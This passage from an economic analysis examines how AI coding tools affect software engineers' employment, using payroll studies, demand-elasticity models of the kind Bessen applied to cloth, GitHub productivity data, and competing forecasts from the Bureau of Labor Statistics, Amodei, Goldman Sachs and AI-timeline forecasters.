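Another objection, made by Frank and colleagues in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026), is that the decline began too early for ChatGPT to have caused it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues agree that exposed occupations diverged from the rest before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic, when office workers kept their jobs more easily than others. But they reply that by November 2022 exposed occupations had returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position relative to the rest. If so, the later fall took them below that position and did more than reverse a pandemic boom.

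The economists have conceded most on timing. In a February 2026 note, *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, they compared young people in exposed and less exposed jobs within the same firm in the same month, to remove the effect of troubles common to the whole firm. With that control, the decline becomes significant only in 2024. They accept that other factors probably caused at least part of the earlier fall, and that the steep drop in young developers' employment has several causes.

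This stricter method used to supply their headline number, which was 13 percent in the first version and 16 percent in the November 2025 version. The August 2026 revision leads with 19 percent, which comes from the simpler method, so the rise from 13 to 16 to 19 partly reflects a change of method. Under the simpler method alone, the increase is from 15 to 19 percent. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary of the revision, the economists say that after improvements to their data the stricter estimates still point in the same direction but depend more on technical choices. They also acknowledge that the gap is larger among ADP's clients than in national surveys. The simpler number is easier to check but does the least to rule out other causes.

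Studies that compare firms that use AI with firms that don't have produced conflicting results. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, used the résumés of 65 million American workers and found that junior employment fell sharply at firms that adopted AI, while senior employment hardly changed. Humlum and Vestergaard's newer work finds the same age pattern in Denmark as in the American payrolls, but the pattern doesn't depend on whether the employer encourages AI use. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a British study found that highly exposed firms slowed their hiring, especially of juniors. All such comparisons share a weakness, because firms choose whether to adopt AI and growing firms are more likely to buy new tools.

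In *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, Raymond and Dillon (2026) studied 5,425 large firms that already paid for GitHub, a service where programmers store and review code. GitHub began selling its AI coding assistant, Copilot, to such firms in January 2023, and used scheduled contract reviews as an opportunity to offer it. The review dates were set before Copilot went on sale, so firms with early reviews were encouraged to adopt AI sooner for reasons unrelated to their need for engineers.

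A review raised the chance that a firm had Copilot a year later by 19.3 percentage points and lowered the logarithm of technical hiring by 0.087. If reviews affect hiring only through Copilot, the whole drop came from the roughly one-fifth of firms that adopted Copilot because of the review. Dividing 0.087 by 0.193 gives a drop of 0.45 in the logarithm, or 36 percent, at those firms. Hiring of junior software engineers fell by about 45 percent. Raymond and Dillon found no change in junior hiring for systems and infrastructure work, which involves less coding, and no detectable change in departures or total technical staff.

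This is the best evidence that AI itself reduces the hiring of beginners, although the size of the effect is very uncertain. The 95 percent confidence interval for the reduction is 3 to 65 percent for technical hiring and 1 to 85 percent for junior software engineers. Dillon works for Microsoft, which owns GitHub, though a finding that Copilot reduces hiring does little to promote the product. The data end in June 2025, so they mostly reflect assistants that suggested code. The agents that now complete whole tasks could have a larger effect.

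### Codified and tacit knowledge

Experiments have often found that AI tools help less experienced programmers the most, which may explain why firms want fewer of them. If AI lets each junior do twice as much routine coding, and the firm has no more of it to do than before, it needs half as many juniors.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues add an explanation based on two kinds of knowledge. Codified knowledge is what people have written down and can teach from a textbook, such as the syntax of a programming language or the standard way to sort a list. Tacit knowledge comes from practice and from working beside experienced people, and may not be written down anywhere. For example, an engineer may know which part of an old payment system breaks when somebody changes it, and which colleague to ask first. Language models learn largely from text, so they should be better at the codified kind. New graduates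 have mostly codified knowledge, while experienced engineers have both.

The payroll data are consistent with this. Employment fell for young workers in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, and it grew faster for experienced workers in occupations that rely on tacit knowledge. The economists also used Anthropic's records of whether people hand tasks over to Claude entirely or work on them with it. Young workers' employment fell in occupations where people mostly hand tasks over, while employment was flat or rising, especially for older workers, where people mostly work with the AI. Interest rates or remote work would not obviously produce that pattern.

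Software fits the account well. Juniors usually get small, well-specified tasks that a colleague can check quickly, while seniors spend more time on design, review and coordination. It is less clear how long this difference will protect senior engineers. Developers now also train coding models by having them write and run programs and learn from the failures, which is closer to practice than to reading. Firms can also write down more of what their engineers know once an AI system can use it.

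### Where senior engineers will come from

By fixing small bugs, beginners learn how a large system works and how it fails. If a firm uses AI for that work instead of hiring a junior engineer, it saves a salary but doesn't train someone who could become a senior engineer.

Firms can cut junior hiring for several years and still find enough experienced people, because earlier employers trained them. A 22-year-old whom nobody hired in mid-2023 would otherwise have reached 5.6 years of experience, the average requirement in software postings at the time, at the start of 2029, so the shortage would begin at about that point. Westby and colleagues warn that students may make it worse if they see the job market and choose another subject. Beginners who settle into other work in the meantime may not come back.

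No single firm has much reason to keep hiring beginners. Training them takes money and senior engineers' time, and a trained engineer can leave for a competitor that paid nothing toward the training. Firms would therefore prefer to hire engineers trained elsewhere, but if they all do this, there will be too few trained engineers to hire.

The problem may partly correct itself. A shortage of senior engineers would raise their pay, and at some point training juniors would become cheaper again, though the results would take years to appear. Raymond and Dillon studied large firms and could not track the people those firms didn't hire, some of whom may be learning the trade at smaller companies. Westby and colleagues suggest that firms may create new entry-level tasks or new kinds of apprenticeship around AI. For example, a junior could learn by checking AI-written code under supervision, although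 it is hard to judge code well without having written much of it.

The shortage would be worst if AI remained able to do a beginner's work but still needed a senior engineer to supervise it. If AI learns to do the senior work as well, firms will need to replace few of their senior engineers, and the lack of trainees will matter little.

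## Whether cheaper software creates more work for engineers

When engineers produce software faster, each program needs fewer of them, but the price may fall far enough that customers order many more programs. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that making a resource more efficient can increase total use of it. For engineers to keep their jobs, software purchases have to grow at least as fast as the output of each engineer.

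### The condition for job growth

Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, derived this condition for cloth, and the same steps work for software. If L engineers each produce A units of output and earn a wage w, total output is A × L. If firms compete hard, the price settles at the labour cost of each unit, w/A. For an engineer who earns $120,000 and finishes 12 features a year, that cost is $10,000 per feature. If AI helps her finish 18, it falls to $6,667.

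Firms produce what customers buy at that price, so the number of engineers equals the quantity bought divided by A. The elasticity of demand, e, is the percentage by which the quantity rises when the price falls by one percent. If e is constant, the quantity is proportional to the price raised to the power −e. Since the price is proportional to 1/A, the quantity is proportional to A^e, and dividing by A gives the number of engineers:

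L ∝ A^(e − 1)

Suppose AI raises output per engineer by 50 percent, so that A goes from 1 to 1.5. If e is 2, customers buy 1.5² = 2.25 times as much software, and firms need 2.25/1.5 = 1.5 times as many engineers. If e is 1, customers buy 1.5 times as much and employment stays the same. If e is 0.5, they buy about 1.22 times as much, and employment falls by about 18 percent.

An equivalent test is whether total spending on software rises. In this model all the money goes to engineers' wages, so at a given wage, more spending means more engineers. In practice, if firms suddenly wanted 50 percent more engineers, they would have to raise wages, which would push software prices back up, so they would hire fewer than that.

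### How demand for cloth ran out

In the nineteenth century, output per worker in American cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold. Consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, so the industry needed roughly three times as much labour. The steel and car industries also added workers for decades while their productivity rose sharply.

The effect later reversed, and employment of production workers by American producers of broadwoven textiles fell from over 300,000 in 1958 to 16,000 in 2011. Foreign competition caused some of the decline, especially after the mid-1990s, but Bessen attributes most of it to technology and changing demand.

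His explanation is that people have many possible uses for a product and value some more than others. They will pay a lot for their first set of clothes, but they buy cotton curtains only when cloth is cheap. Suppose there are 100 possible uses, worth $1, $2 and so on up to $100, and people buy cloth for every use worth more than the price. A 50 percent productivity gain that cuts the price from $90 to $60 raises sales from 10 units to 40. Spending rises from $900 to $2,400, so employment more than doubles. A later gain of the same size, which cuts the price from $30 to $20, raises sales only from 70 to 80. Spending drops from $2,100 to $1,600, and employment falls by about a quarter.

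Bessen proved that, for several common distributions of value, the elasticity of demand falls from above 1 at high prices to below 1 at low ones. An industry can therefore add jobs for decades as it automates and then lose them as it automates further. We can't tell from the past growth of software employment how close software is to that turning point.

### Evidence on demand for software

Bessen thinks the point at which productivity gains start to reduce developer employment is still some way off. He calculates that US software output per developer, adjusted for price changes, grew 3.9 percent a year from 2003 to 2022 and 6.0 percent a year from 2022 to 2025, and the number of developers rose as well. Output per developer rose 150 percent over the whole period, so he finds it hard to see why another 50 percent would start to reduce employment.

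Total output grew about 9.3 percent a year, faster than output per developer, but Bessen does not state which years this figure covers. If it covers 2022 to 2025, the number of developers grew by about 3 percent a year, which roughly fits the household survey. If it covers 2003 to 2025, the number grew by nearly 5 percent a year.

If falling prices caused all of the growth in output, the elasticity would be about 1.5 over the shorter period and 2.1 over the longer one. But demand for software also grew because people became richer, bought smartphones and moved their shopping and banking online. An elasticity of 0.8, together with steady growth from these other causes, could produce the same growth in output. Bessen has shown that demand outgrew productivity, but not that it would keep doing so if productivity suddenly jumped.

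The data since 2022 do not settle the question either. With a constant elasticity of 2 and nothing else changing, the number of engineers should have grown faster once productivity growth rose from 3.9 to 6.0 percent. Crane and Soto found that growth in coding jobs instead slowed sharply. Higher interest rates could have hidden a strong response to cheaper software, but a drop in the elasticity would have produced much the same slowdown. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) treats the question as an empirical one that productivity gains alone cannot answer.

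The speed of the gain also matters. The 150 percent gain took 22 years, which gave customers time to think of new uses and firms time to build them. A company can cut its engineering staff in a quarter, but a hospital may need years to decide what to do with three times as much software. If AI delivers a large gain quickly, engineers could lose jobs at first even if the long-run elasticity is well above 1.

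### Do prices fall when costs do?

The formula assumes that firms pass on their savings, but measured software prices have not been falling. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Producer Price Index by Industry* (2026) shows packaged software at 110.2 in March 2026, up from 100 in May 2022. That is a rise of about 2.5 percent a year, probably no faster than prices in general. Consumer prices for computer software and accessories rose 17 percent in the year to June 2026, the largest increase on record, according to the brokerage Schwab (2026).

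These indexes have known faults. The consumer index makes no explicit adjustment for quality, so if a spreadsheet program gains a built-in language model and its price goes up, the whole increase counts as inflation (Federal Reserve, 2026). The Federal Reserve note estimates that one possible quality adjustment, together with a correction for mismatched product categories, could remove well over half of the rise. Fleming (2024) found that official figures for 2015 to 2021 understated the fall in software prices by 4.4 percentage points. Bessen's productivity figures also depend on the price index, because a faster fall in prices means more measured output for the same sales.

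Firms may also keep part of the savings as profit. If they pass on half of each gain, the price falls with the square root of A, the exponent in the formula becomes e/2 − 1, and employment grows only if e is above 2. If firms pass on nothing and the product doesn't improve, customers buy no more than before, and a 50 percent productivity gain removes a third of the jobs.

This is less of a problem than it seems, because most developers don't work for companies that sell packaged software. A bank that writes its own software is both buyer and seller, so when its developers finish a feature in two-thirds of the time, the bank gets the saving immediately. The national accounts are of little help in checking how banks respond. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) explains that the accounts value in-house software by what firms pay their developers, so measured output doesn't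 change if the same staff write twice as much.

### More code, but little more use

The formula also needs the right value of A. Engineers can easily count code, but customers pay for software that does something useful.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. The researchers compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar one who had been active in the same week a year earlier, to avoid a comparison group that included undetected AI users. Developers using all generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, produced 2.8 times as many commits (saved sets of changes). But they worked on only 1.5 times as many projects and published only 1.3 times as many releases, the packaged versions that users can install. The release figure excludes any effect of the agents that work alone, which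 the researchers could not isolate.

They explain the shrinking gains by treating software production as a chain in which lines of code become files, files become commits and so on up to a release, with some human review or judgement at each step. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between the output of one stage and the human effort at the next is 0.25. (This measures how easily one input can replace another, and is separate from the elasticity of demand.) At 0.25 the two are strong complements, so extra code adds little output without extra people to check it. Their estimates imply that an unlimited supply of free code would raise the output of the next stage by at most 59 percent. After the remaining stages, releases would rise by only about 9 percent if human effort stayed the same.

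Agents do better than that because they also help with some of the later stages. The researchers say agents working alone can produce commits and pull requests (proposed changes for a colleague to approve), but have no role in assembling projects or publishing releases, the last two stages.

The extra software has not found many users yet. New iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026, and new Chrome extensions more than doubled. In both stores, and in Google's Android store, total use of new apps in the three months after release stayed flat or fell. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from 79 to 86 percent. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the additional apps are worse or whether people don't have time to discover them. If the limit is people's time, demand for consumer apps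 may already be near the point that cotton reached. But their marketplace data leave out business and internal software, where most developers probably work and where the backlog of unbuilt software is probably larger.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at a medium-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief told its engineers to double their output of merged pull requests within a year. Pull requests per active developer rose 109 percent, from 21.2 to 44.3 a month. Part of that increase came from company-wide trends, and the researchers' main estimate of the effect of AI is a 46 percent increase. Two stricter methods put the initial effect at between 14 and 18 percent. Neither result is clearly distinguishable from chance, although the researchers think these methods understate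 a gain that grows with use.

The developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request nearly doubled in size. The share of pull requests that the company later reversed did not rise. He and colleagues could not measure what the extra code was worth to customers.

By April 2026 the company was spending $856 a month per developer on Claude Code, about 8 percent of the median American developer's pay, so the cost of each pull request fell by almost half. Total pull requests rose 3.1-fold, which means nearly 50 percent more people were submitting them. The formula predicts this when demand is elastic, but the evidence comes from one growing company that gave its developers unlimited access to AI tools. He and colleagues did not study hiring, and some of the new contributors were probably managers who had written little code before.

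The predicted effect on jobs depends heavily on whether A is measured by commits or by releases. With A at 2.8, the figure for commits, an elasticity of 0.5 means 40 percent fewer engineers and an elasticity of 2 means 180 percent more. With A at 1.3, the figure for releases, the range is from 12 percent fewer to 30 percent more. The human bottlenecks that hold back releases therefore protect engineers' jobs if demand is inelastic and limit the number of new jobs if it is elastic. Releases are closer to what customers buy, so 1.3 is the better guide to the tools of early 2026. It will be too low if agents take over more of the later stages.

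### Software that needs no engineers

Everything so far assumes that each piece of software needs some human labour. Bessen's model of cloth excludes complete automation, which he considered rare. In his March 2026 article, he names complete automation as one way that software employment could fall.

Suppose AI, working without engineers, makes a share s of the software that customers buy, and engineers make the rest. The number of engineers is then proportional to (1 − s) × A^(e − 1). The table shows how employment changes when the remaining engineers are 50 percent more productive.

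| Elasticity of demand | No software made without engineers | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +50% | +20% | −10% |
| 1 | 0% | −20% | −40% |
| 0.5 | −18% | −35% | −51% |

Even with a demand elasticity of 2, engineers lose jobs overall once AI makes more than a third of all software without them. The calculation doesn't account for customers who might abandon engineer-built products for cheap automated ones, or who might need more engineers to connect the automated ones to their existing systems.

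Automating most of every engineer's job has a very different effect from automating all of some jobs. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar* (Lichtenberg, 2026) that if AI does 90 percent of a job, people will do the other 10 percent and become ten times as productive. At that level of productivity, an elasticity of demand of 1.2 gives 58 percent more engineers, and an elasticity of 0.8 gives 37 percent fewer. But if AI does the last 10 percent too, no engineers are needed, whatever the elasticity. The optimistic argument is therefore most fragile where AI is most capable, because it depends on the small part of the work that is left.

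According to *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026), a technology expands an occupation only if demand is elastic and the technology is a poor substitute for people. In one example, doubling AI's efficiency raises output by only a third because human skill is hard to replace. When people are easier to replace, output rises more, but less of it depends on them.

By late 2026, agents were much closer to writing small, well-defined programs without engineers. Malo and colleagues measure the length of a software task by how long it would take a skilled person. They report that the length of task the best agents complete half the time has doubled about every 129 days since 2023. For a model released in April 2026, it was about 17 hours, slightly beyond what the test can measure reliably. At an 80 percent success rate, it was 3.1 hours. The series ends in April, and newer models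 are stronger. On a test in which agents build a web application from a short description, recent models scored between 86 and 92 percent. These scores average the results of functional tests, so the share of applications that worked completely may be lower. The test doesn't cover security or maintenance.

The Craft suite is an example of what agents can build with little human direction. Its developers set out to recreate twelve commercial programs, including Photoshop, Word and Excel, and accumulated 2.6 million lines of code in 12 days. The agents had written instructions to work on their own and to ask a human only about licensing, publishing or secrets. Hundreds of outside contributors also proposed changes. According to the project's own roadmaps, the typical program is about 50 percent ready for real work.

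Some customers are already building their own software. In a McKinsey survey cited by Malo and colleagues, 32 percent of respondents said their organisation had decided not to buy at least one software product or feature because it could build it with coding agents. Whether this reduces work for engineers depends on whether the organisation's own engineers build the software or someone else, such as an accountant, does so with an AI tool. A shift away from buying software is not yet visible in national spending, where packaged software rose from 46.3 to 49.6 percent of American software investment between 2022 and 2025. In a separate survey of developers whose organisations build their own tools, 77 percent built small scripts and only 19 percent said they were replacing a paid vendor.

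Established systems are a harder test because they need people who know how the parts fit together. At the company that He and colleagues studied, adopting AI raised output by 44 percent in code repositories created since 2022, but by only 12 percent in older ones, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. Yet by April 2026, AI wrote about 90 percent of the company's pull requests, and the share that any human reviewed had fallen from 89 to 68 percent. People still decided what to build and were responsible for the result, so few of these changes were made entirely without engineers. The share s is probably still small, and concentrated in scripts and simple tools that few firms would have hired an engineer to write. It would seriously threaten employment if agents could maintain the older systems that banks and hospitals run on.

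## Forecasts of job losses in software and other office work

US government statisticians expect software employment to keep growing until 2035, while the head of one of the largest AI companies has warned that half of all entry-level office jobs could disappear by 2030. Forecasters disagree partly about what AI will be able to do, but more about how fast firms will adopt it and how quickly people who lose their jobs will find new ones.

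### The official projection

Every year the Bureau of Labor Statistics projects employment in each occupation ten years ahead. In August 2026 it projected that jobs for software developers, quality analysts and testers would grow 10 percent, from 1,905,400 in 2025 to 2,090,800 in 2035. That is about three times the projected rate for all occupations, but it is down from 15 percent in the previous year's projections and 17 percent the year before that.

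Growth of 10 percent over a decade is just under 1 percent a year, close to the 1 percent a year that Crane and Soto found for coding jobs since ChatGPT's release. The new projection therefore looks much like another decade of the recent slowdown. The Bureau expects the growth to come from AI products, robots, connected devices and spending on computer security.

The Bureau expects 106,100 openings a year, but only about 18,500 of them come from projected growth. The rest arise because employers have to replace people who retire or change occupation. If firms stopped replacing these workers, the occupation would shrink by almost 5 percent a year, or about a fifth in five years, even with no layoffs.

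In *Employment Projections* (2026), the Bureau of Labor Statistics projects the size of the labour force, then the output of the whole economy and of each industry, and finally the occupations each industry will need. It assumes full employment in 2035, so the number of workers determines the total number of jobs. The projection therefore cannot show mass unemployment, whatever effect AI has. It is useful for comparing occupations but is not evidence that office workers as a whole will keep their jobs.

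The Bureau also assumes that technology will advance at its historical pace. It considered assuming that AI would speed up productivity growth, but under its method, an equal rise in every industry would increase output without changing the number of jobs. The job projections would change only if AI raised productivity more in some industries than in others, and the Bureau says it has no data to estimate such differences. It adjusts for new technology only where it finds convincing evidence of a lasting change.

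The Bureau warns that if technology advances much faster than it has in the past, its methods "are unlikely to yield reasonable results". It describes the projections as what would happen under its assumptions, not as a forecast, a distinction that news reports and career guides usually leave out.

### Amodei's warning

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years. He gave no probability, but said a future with a booming economy and 20 percent of people out of work was very possible. Axios describes a sequence in which firms stop creating jobs, then stop replacing people who leave, and then replace the remaining staff with AI agents almost overnight.

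The two parts of the warning depend on different assumptions. Firms could halve their entry-level jobs without dismissing anyone if they hired half as many beginners for a few years.

Unemployment of 10 percent is much harder to reach. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, count 62 percent of American workers, or about 100 million people, in management, professional, sales and office jobs. If a fifth of these jobs are entry-level, losing half of the entry-level jobs would put 10 million people out of work. That would raise unemployment from 4.2 percent, its level in June 2026, to about 10 percent, but only if almost none of them found another job. Reaching 20 percent would take about 26 million more unemployed people than in June 2026, so many experienced workers would have to lose their jobs too.

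Amodei has restated the warning several times, with different emphasis. According to Lichtenberg, Amodei described AI in January 2026 as a general substitute for human labour that could create a lasting underclass. In May he was more hopeful and stressed how much AI could raise people's productivity. In June, Business Today (2026) quoted him as saying that AI may cause "significant enduring job loss" because of how it replicates human thinking. Anthropic was more guarded that month, writing in *A policy framework for AI's impact on work* (2026) that some displacement may be unavoidable but that it could not say how much.

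IBTimes UK's *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years* (2026) repeated the five-year warning in late November, 18 months after Amodei first gave it. The forecast can't be checked if the five years restart with every headline. Counted from the original interview, they end in May 2030.

### Goldman Sachs's rising estimate

Goldman Sachs's economists forecast how many workers AI will displace, a much larger number than it will leave unemployed. Goldman Sachs's *How Will AI Affect the Global Workforce?* (2025) estimated that AI would displace 6 to 7 percent of American workers if firms adopted it widely, with a range of 3 to 14 percent under other assumptions. It listed computer programmers among the occupations most at risk. Goldman Sachs's *How Will AI Affect the US Labor Market?* (2026) gave the same 6 to 7 percent estimate in March 2026. By July the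 estimate was 9 percent, or about 15 million people, according to the Miami Herald's *Goldman Sachs sends strong wake-up call to Americans on AI job impact* (2026).

The increase comes from a change in how Goldman converts productivity gains into lost jobs, not from an expectation of more powerful AI. In both 2025 and 2026, it forecast that full adoption would raise productivity by 15 percent. The conversion now includes people whom employers gradually push out as well as those who show up as unemployed. According to the newspaper, each 1 percent gain in productivity now adds half a percentage point to job destruction. That would give 7.5 percent, so either the unrounded rate behind the 9 percent forecast is nearer 0.6 or the calculation includes something that the article leaves out.

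Goldman's 2025 report forecast unemployment with a different rule of thumb, that each extra percentage point of productivity growth from technology temporarily raises the unemployment rate by 0.3 points. A 15 percent gain spread over ten years is about 1.5 points a year, which implies a rise of 0.45 points, close to the half point Goldman forecast. In March, Goldman put the rise at 0.6 points.

These figures can be small even with 15 million displaced workers because most people who lose a job find another. The number unemployed at any moment is roughly the number displaced each year multiplied by the time they spend looking. If 1.5 million people are displaced each year and take six months to find work, 750,000 are unemployed at any time, less than half a percent of the labour force. Joseph Briggs, who co-leads Goldman's global economics research, points out that the economy already creates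 about 30 million jobs a year and destroys 29 million. A 5 percent increase in job creation would add 1.5 million jobs a year, enough for everyone AI displaces.

Briggs stresses that the result depends heavily on how fast the displacement happens. If the same 15 million people lost their jobs within two years and each needed a year to find work, about 7.5 million would be unemployed at once, and the unemployment rate would rise from 4.2 to almost 9 percent. That is close to the bottom of Amodei's range, though it uses Goldman's number of displaced workers. Two MIT economists who appeared with Briggs on Goldman's podcast disagreed with him in opposite directions. Neil Thompson expects firms to adopt AI more slowly than the models suggest, while Daron Acemoglu expects a net loss of routine jobs over the next five years.

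### When AI could do the work

The AI Futures Project, a research group that accepts donations from the public, forecasts what AI will be able to do. Its director, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI. Its forecasts use three milestones:

- Automated Coder: a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.
- Superhuman AI Researcher: the company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.
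- Top-Expert-Dominating AI: AI is better than the top human experts at virtually every task, and could automate all white-collar work.

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI company reaches this milestone when it would rather lose all its engineers than its AI coding tools. It could still employ engineers because it gets more from the two together, just as a firm that would rather lose its accounting department than its electricity supply keeps both.

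Forecasts for advanced AI moved sharply earlier in November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all think the Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, gave the Superhuman AI Researcher only a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029.

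Lifland and colleagues rely mainly on an estimate by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. METR calculated that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI causes about 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues convert this into a 1.7-fold speedup due to AI and extend it forward in several ways, which give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. Most of these methods extrapolate the same recent acceleration, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks. Even the most aggressive version of the group's own model had put the probability of such fast progress below 4 percent.

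*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects reactions to METR's estimate. Some other forecasters also moved their predicted dates earlier, including the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel, who now expects AI far beyond human ability by 2030, but many people were sceptical.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Horizon | Main assumption | Forecaster's interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bureau of Labor Statistics | 10% more jobs for developers, quality analysts and testers | 2035 | Full employment, and technology advancing at its past pace | Public agency with nothing to sell; reluctant to make speculative adjustments |
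| Amodei | Half of entry-level office jobs gone, unemployment of 10–20% | 2026–2030 | Firms adopt AI quickly and few displaced workers soon find other jobs | Sells the AI that would do the work |
| Goldman Sachs | 9% of workers displaced, unemployment up by less than a point | About ten years | 15% productivity gain, spread evenly, with new jobs replacing lost ones | Serves investors, many of whom hold AI shares |
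| Lifland and colleagues | AI that outperforms the best human researchers; possibly AI that can do all office work | 2027 | Recent acceleration continues, with no deliberate slowdown | Campaigns for a pause in AI development |

Critics accused Amodei of hyping his product. His warning of 20 percent unemployment makes that accusation less convincing, because such a warning invites regulation and taxes, and in the same interview he proposed that the government take perhaps 3 percent of AI companies' revenue. Even if his forecast is sincere, it may reflect his experience at a company that uses AI far more than most employers do.

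### Forecasts that have come due

In March 2025, Amodei predicted that AI would write 90 percent of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within a year. His prediction was much too early for the software industry as a whole. By June 2026, AI was producing most of the code at the major AI companies, according to Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026). At the medium-sized software company that He and colleagues studied, AI was writing about 90 percent of pull requests by April 2026, 13 months after the prediction. That company had pushed its staff hard to use AI, so the typical employer was probably further behind.

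Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in January 2025 that AI able to work as a mid-level engineer would probably exist that year, and that it would eventually reduce the need for people to write code. AI gained that coding ability roughly on schedule, judging by the task lengths that Malo and colleagues report. Zuckerberg gave no date for the reduced need for engineers, which so far appears mainly as less hiring of beginners.

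Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts from the previous 18 months and found that most had underestimated progress. In August 2025, Todd, who co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, had predicted that AI would score 23 percent on LiveCodeBench Pro, a hard programming test, by the end of 2026. His forecast was more optimistic than the average expert's, but AI reached 53 percent by the end of 2025. Leaders of AI companies were among the few who overestimated progress. Todd's rule is that what they expect in six months happens in six to 18 months, and Amodei's prediction about code fits this rule.

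Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) of the AI Futures Project, in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that the measurable trends in their scenario *AI 2027* had moved at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. They raised this estimate to about 75 percent in July 2026. Kokotajlo's forecast dates have moved later and then earlier again. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, his median for the start of runaway AI progress moved from 2027 to 2028 while the group was still writing the scenario, and the other members had later dates. Around the start of 2026, his date for the Automated Coder was late 2029. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, reported in August that their dates had barely changed, but within three months they had changed a great deal. The group revises its dates in response to evidence, but they could easily move by a year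 or two again.

Official projections can miss as well. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projected that the number of computer programmers would fall by 9.6 percent between 2023 and 2033, and a year later it projected a fall of 6 percent, or 7,200 jobs, between 2024 and 2034. That implies roughly 120,000 programmers in 2024 and 113,000 in 2034. Employers reported only 92,230 in May 2025. The two counts differ somewhat because the projections include the self-employed, and employers have also been retitling programmers as developers. Still, the Bureau correctly projected a decline but greatly underestimated its size, in an occupation that people often cite as proof of AI's effect on coding.

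Forecasts of large effects on employment have so far been wrong or too early. Todd notes that most forecasters, himself included, correctly expected little effect on jobs by now. The shortest period in Amodei's forecast, one year, ended in May 2026 with unemployment close to 4 percent. Lichtenberg reports that McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, updated his earlier analysis with newer data and still found no relative rise in unemployment among exposed workers. In July, McCrory said he did not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably within a year. If he is right, unemployment will still be near 4 percent in the summer of 2027, unless something other than AI raises it. Lifland and colleagues forecast that an AI that outperforms the best human researchers will arrive that same year.

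### Why both kinds of forecast can be right

Korinek, McCrory and their colleagues built a model that shows how very capable AI can coexist with low unemployment. It multiplies the share of all work tasks that AI can do by the share of those tasks for which people use it. For mid-2026 they put these shares at 14 and 10 percent, so AI takes part in only 1.4 percent of the work in the economy. If AI could do half of all work tasks, as in their most extreme scenario for 2030, but people still used it for only 10 percent of those tasks, it would take part in 5 percent of work, about the same as in their mildest scenario. Korinek told NPR (*A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact*, 2026) that AI can't affect the economy if nobody uses it.

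The next step is to estimate how much of that work AI does alone and how many new tasks it creates for people. Displaced office workers then look for new jobs, many of them outside office work, where engineers have to compete for jobs such as electrician or nurse. The model's three scenarios for 2030 differ at every step.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks AI is able to do | 20% | 30% | 50% |
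| Share of those tasks for which people use it | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of that use in which AI works alone | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| Change in office employment since mid-2026 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Unemployment among office workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment among all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the substantial scenario, unemployment is 0.8 percentage points above its normal 3.8 percent, close to what Goldman expects. In the extreme scenario, it reaches the lower part of Amodei's range. Korinek and colleagues do not assign probabilities to any of the scenarios. They also surveyed 10,980 American adults, of whom 24 percent thought AI could already build and maintain a working software product and 27 percent thought it never would. Running the median answers through the model gives results close to the substantial scenario.

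Unemployment figures alone can also understate the harm to engineers and other office workers, because some of it comes through lower pay. In the extreme scenario, office pay adjusts slowly and ends 11.5 percent below the level it would have reached without AI. If pay could fall at once, office unemployment would be only 2.6 percent, but pay would be more than 42 percent lower. If pay hardly moved, unemployment would be 24 percent.

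The model in Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* treats all office workers as a single group, so it has no separate forecast for software engineers, and it can't follow individuals. The paper reports that some economists who reviewed it doubted that occupations exposed to AI will shrink at all. Software could be one that grows, if demand for it is elastic enough. Others thought the model may underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress in general.

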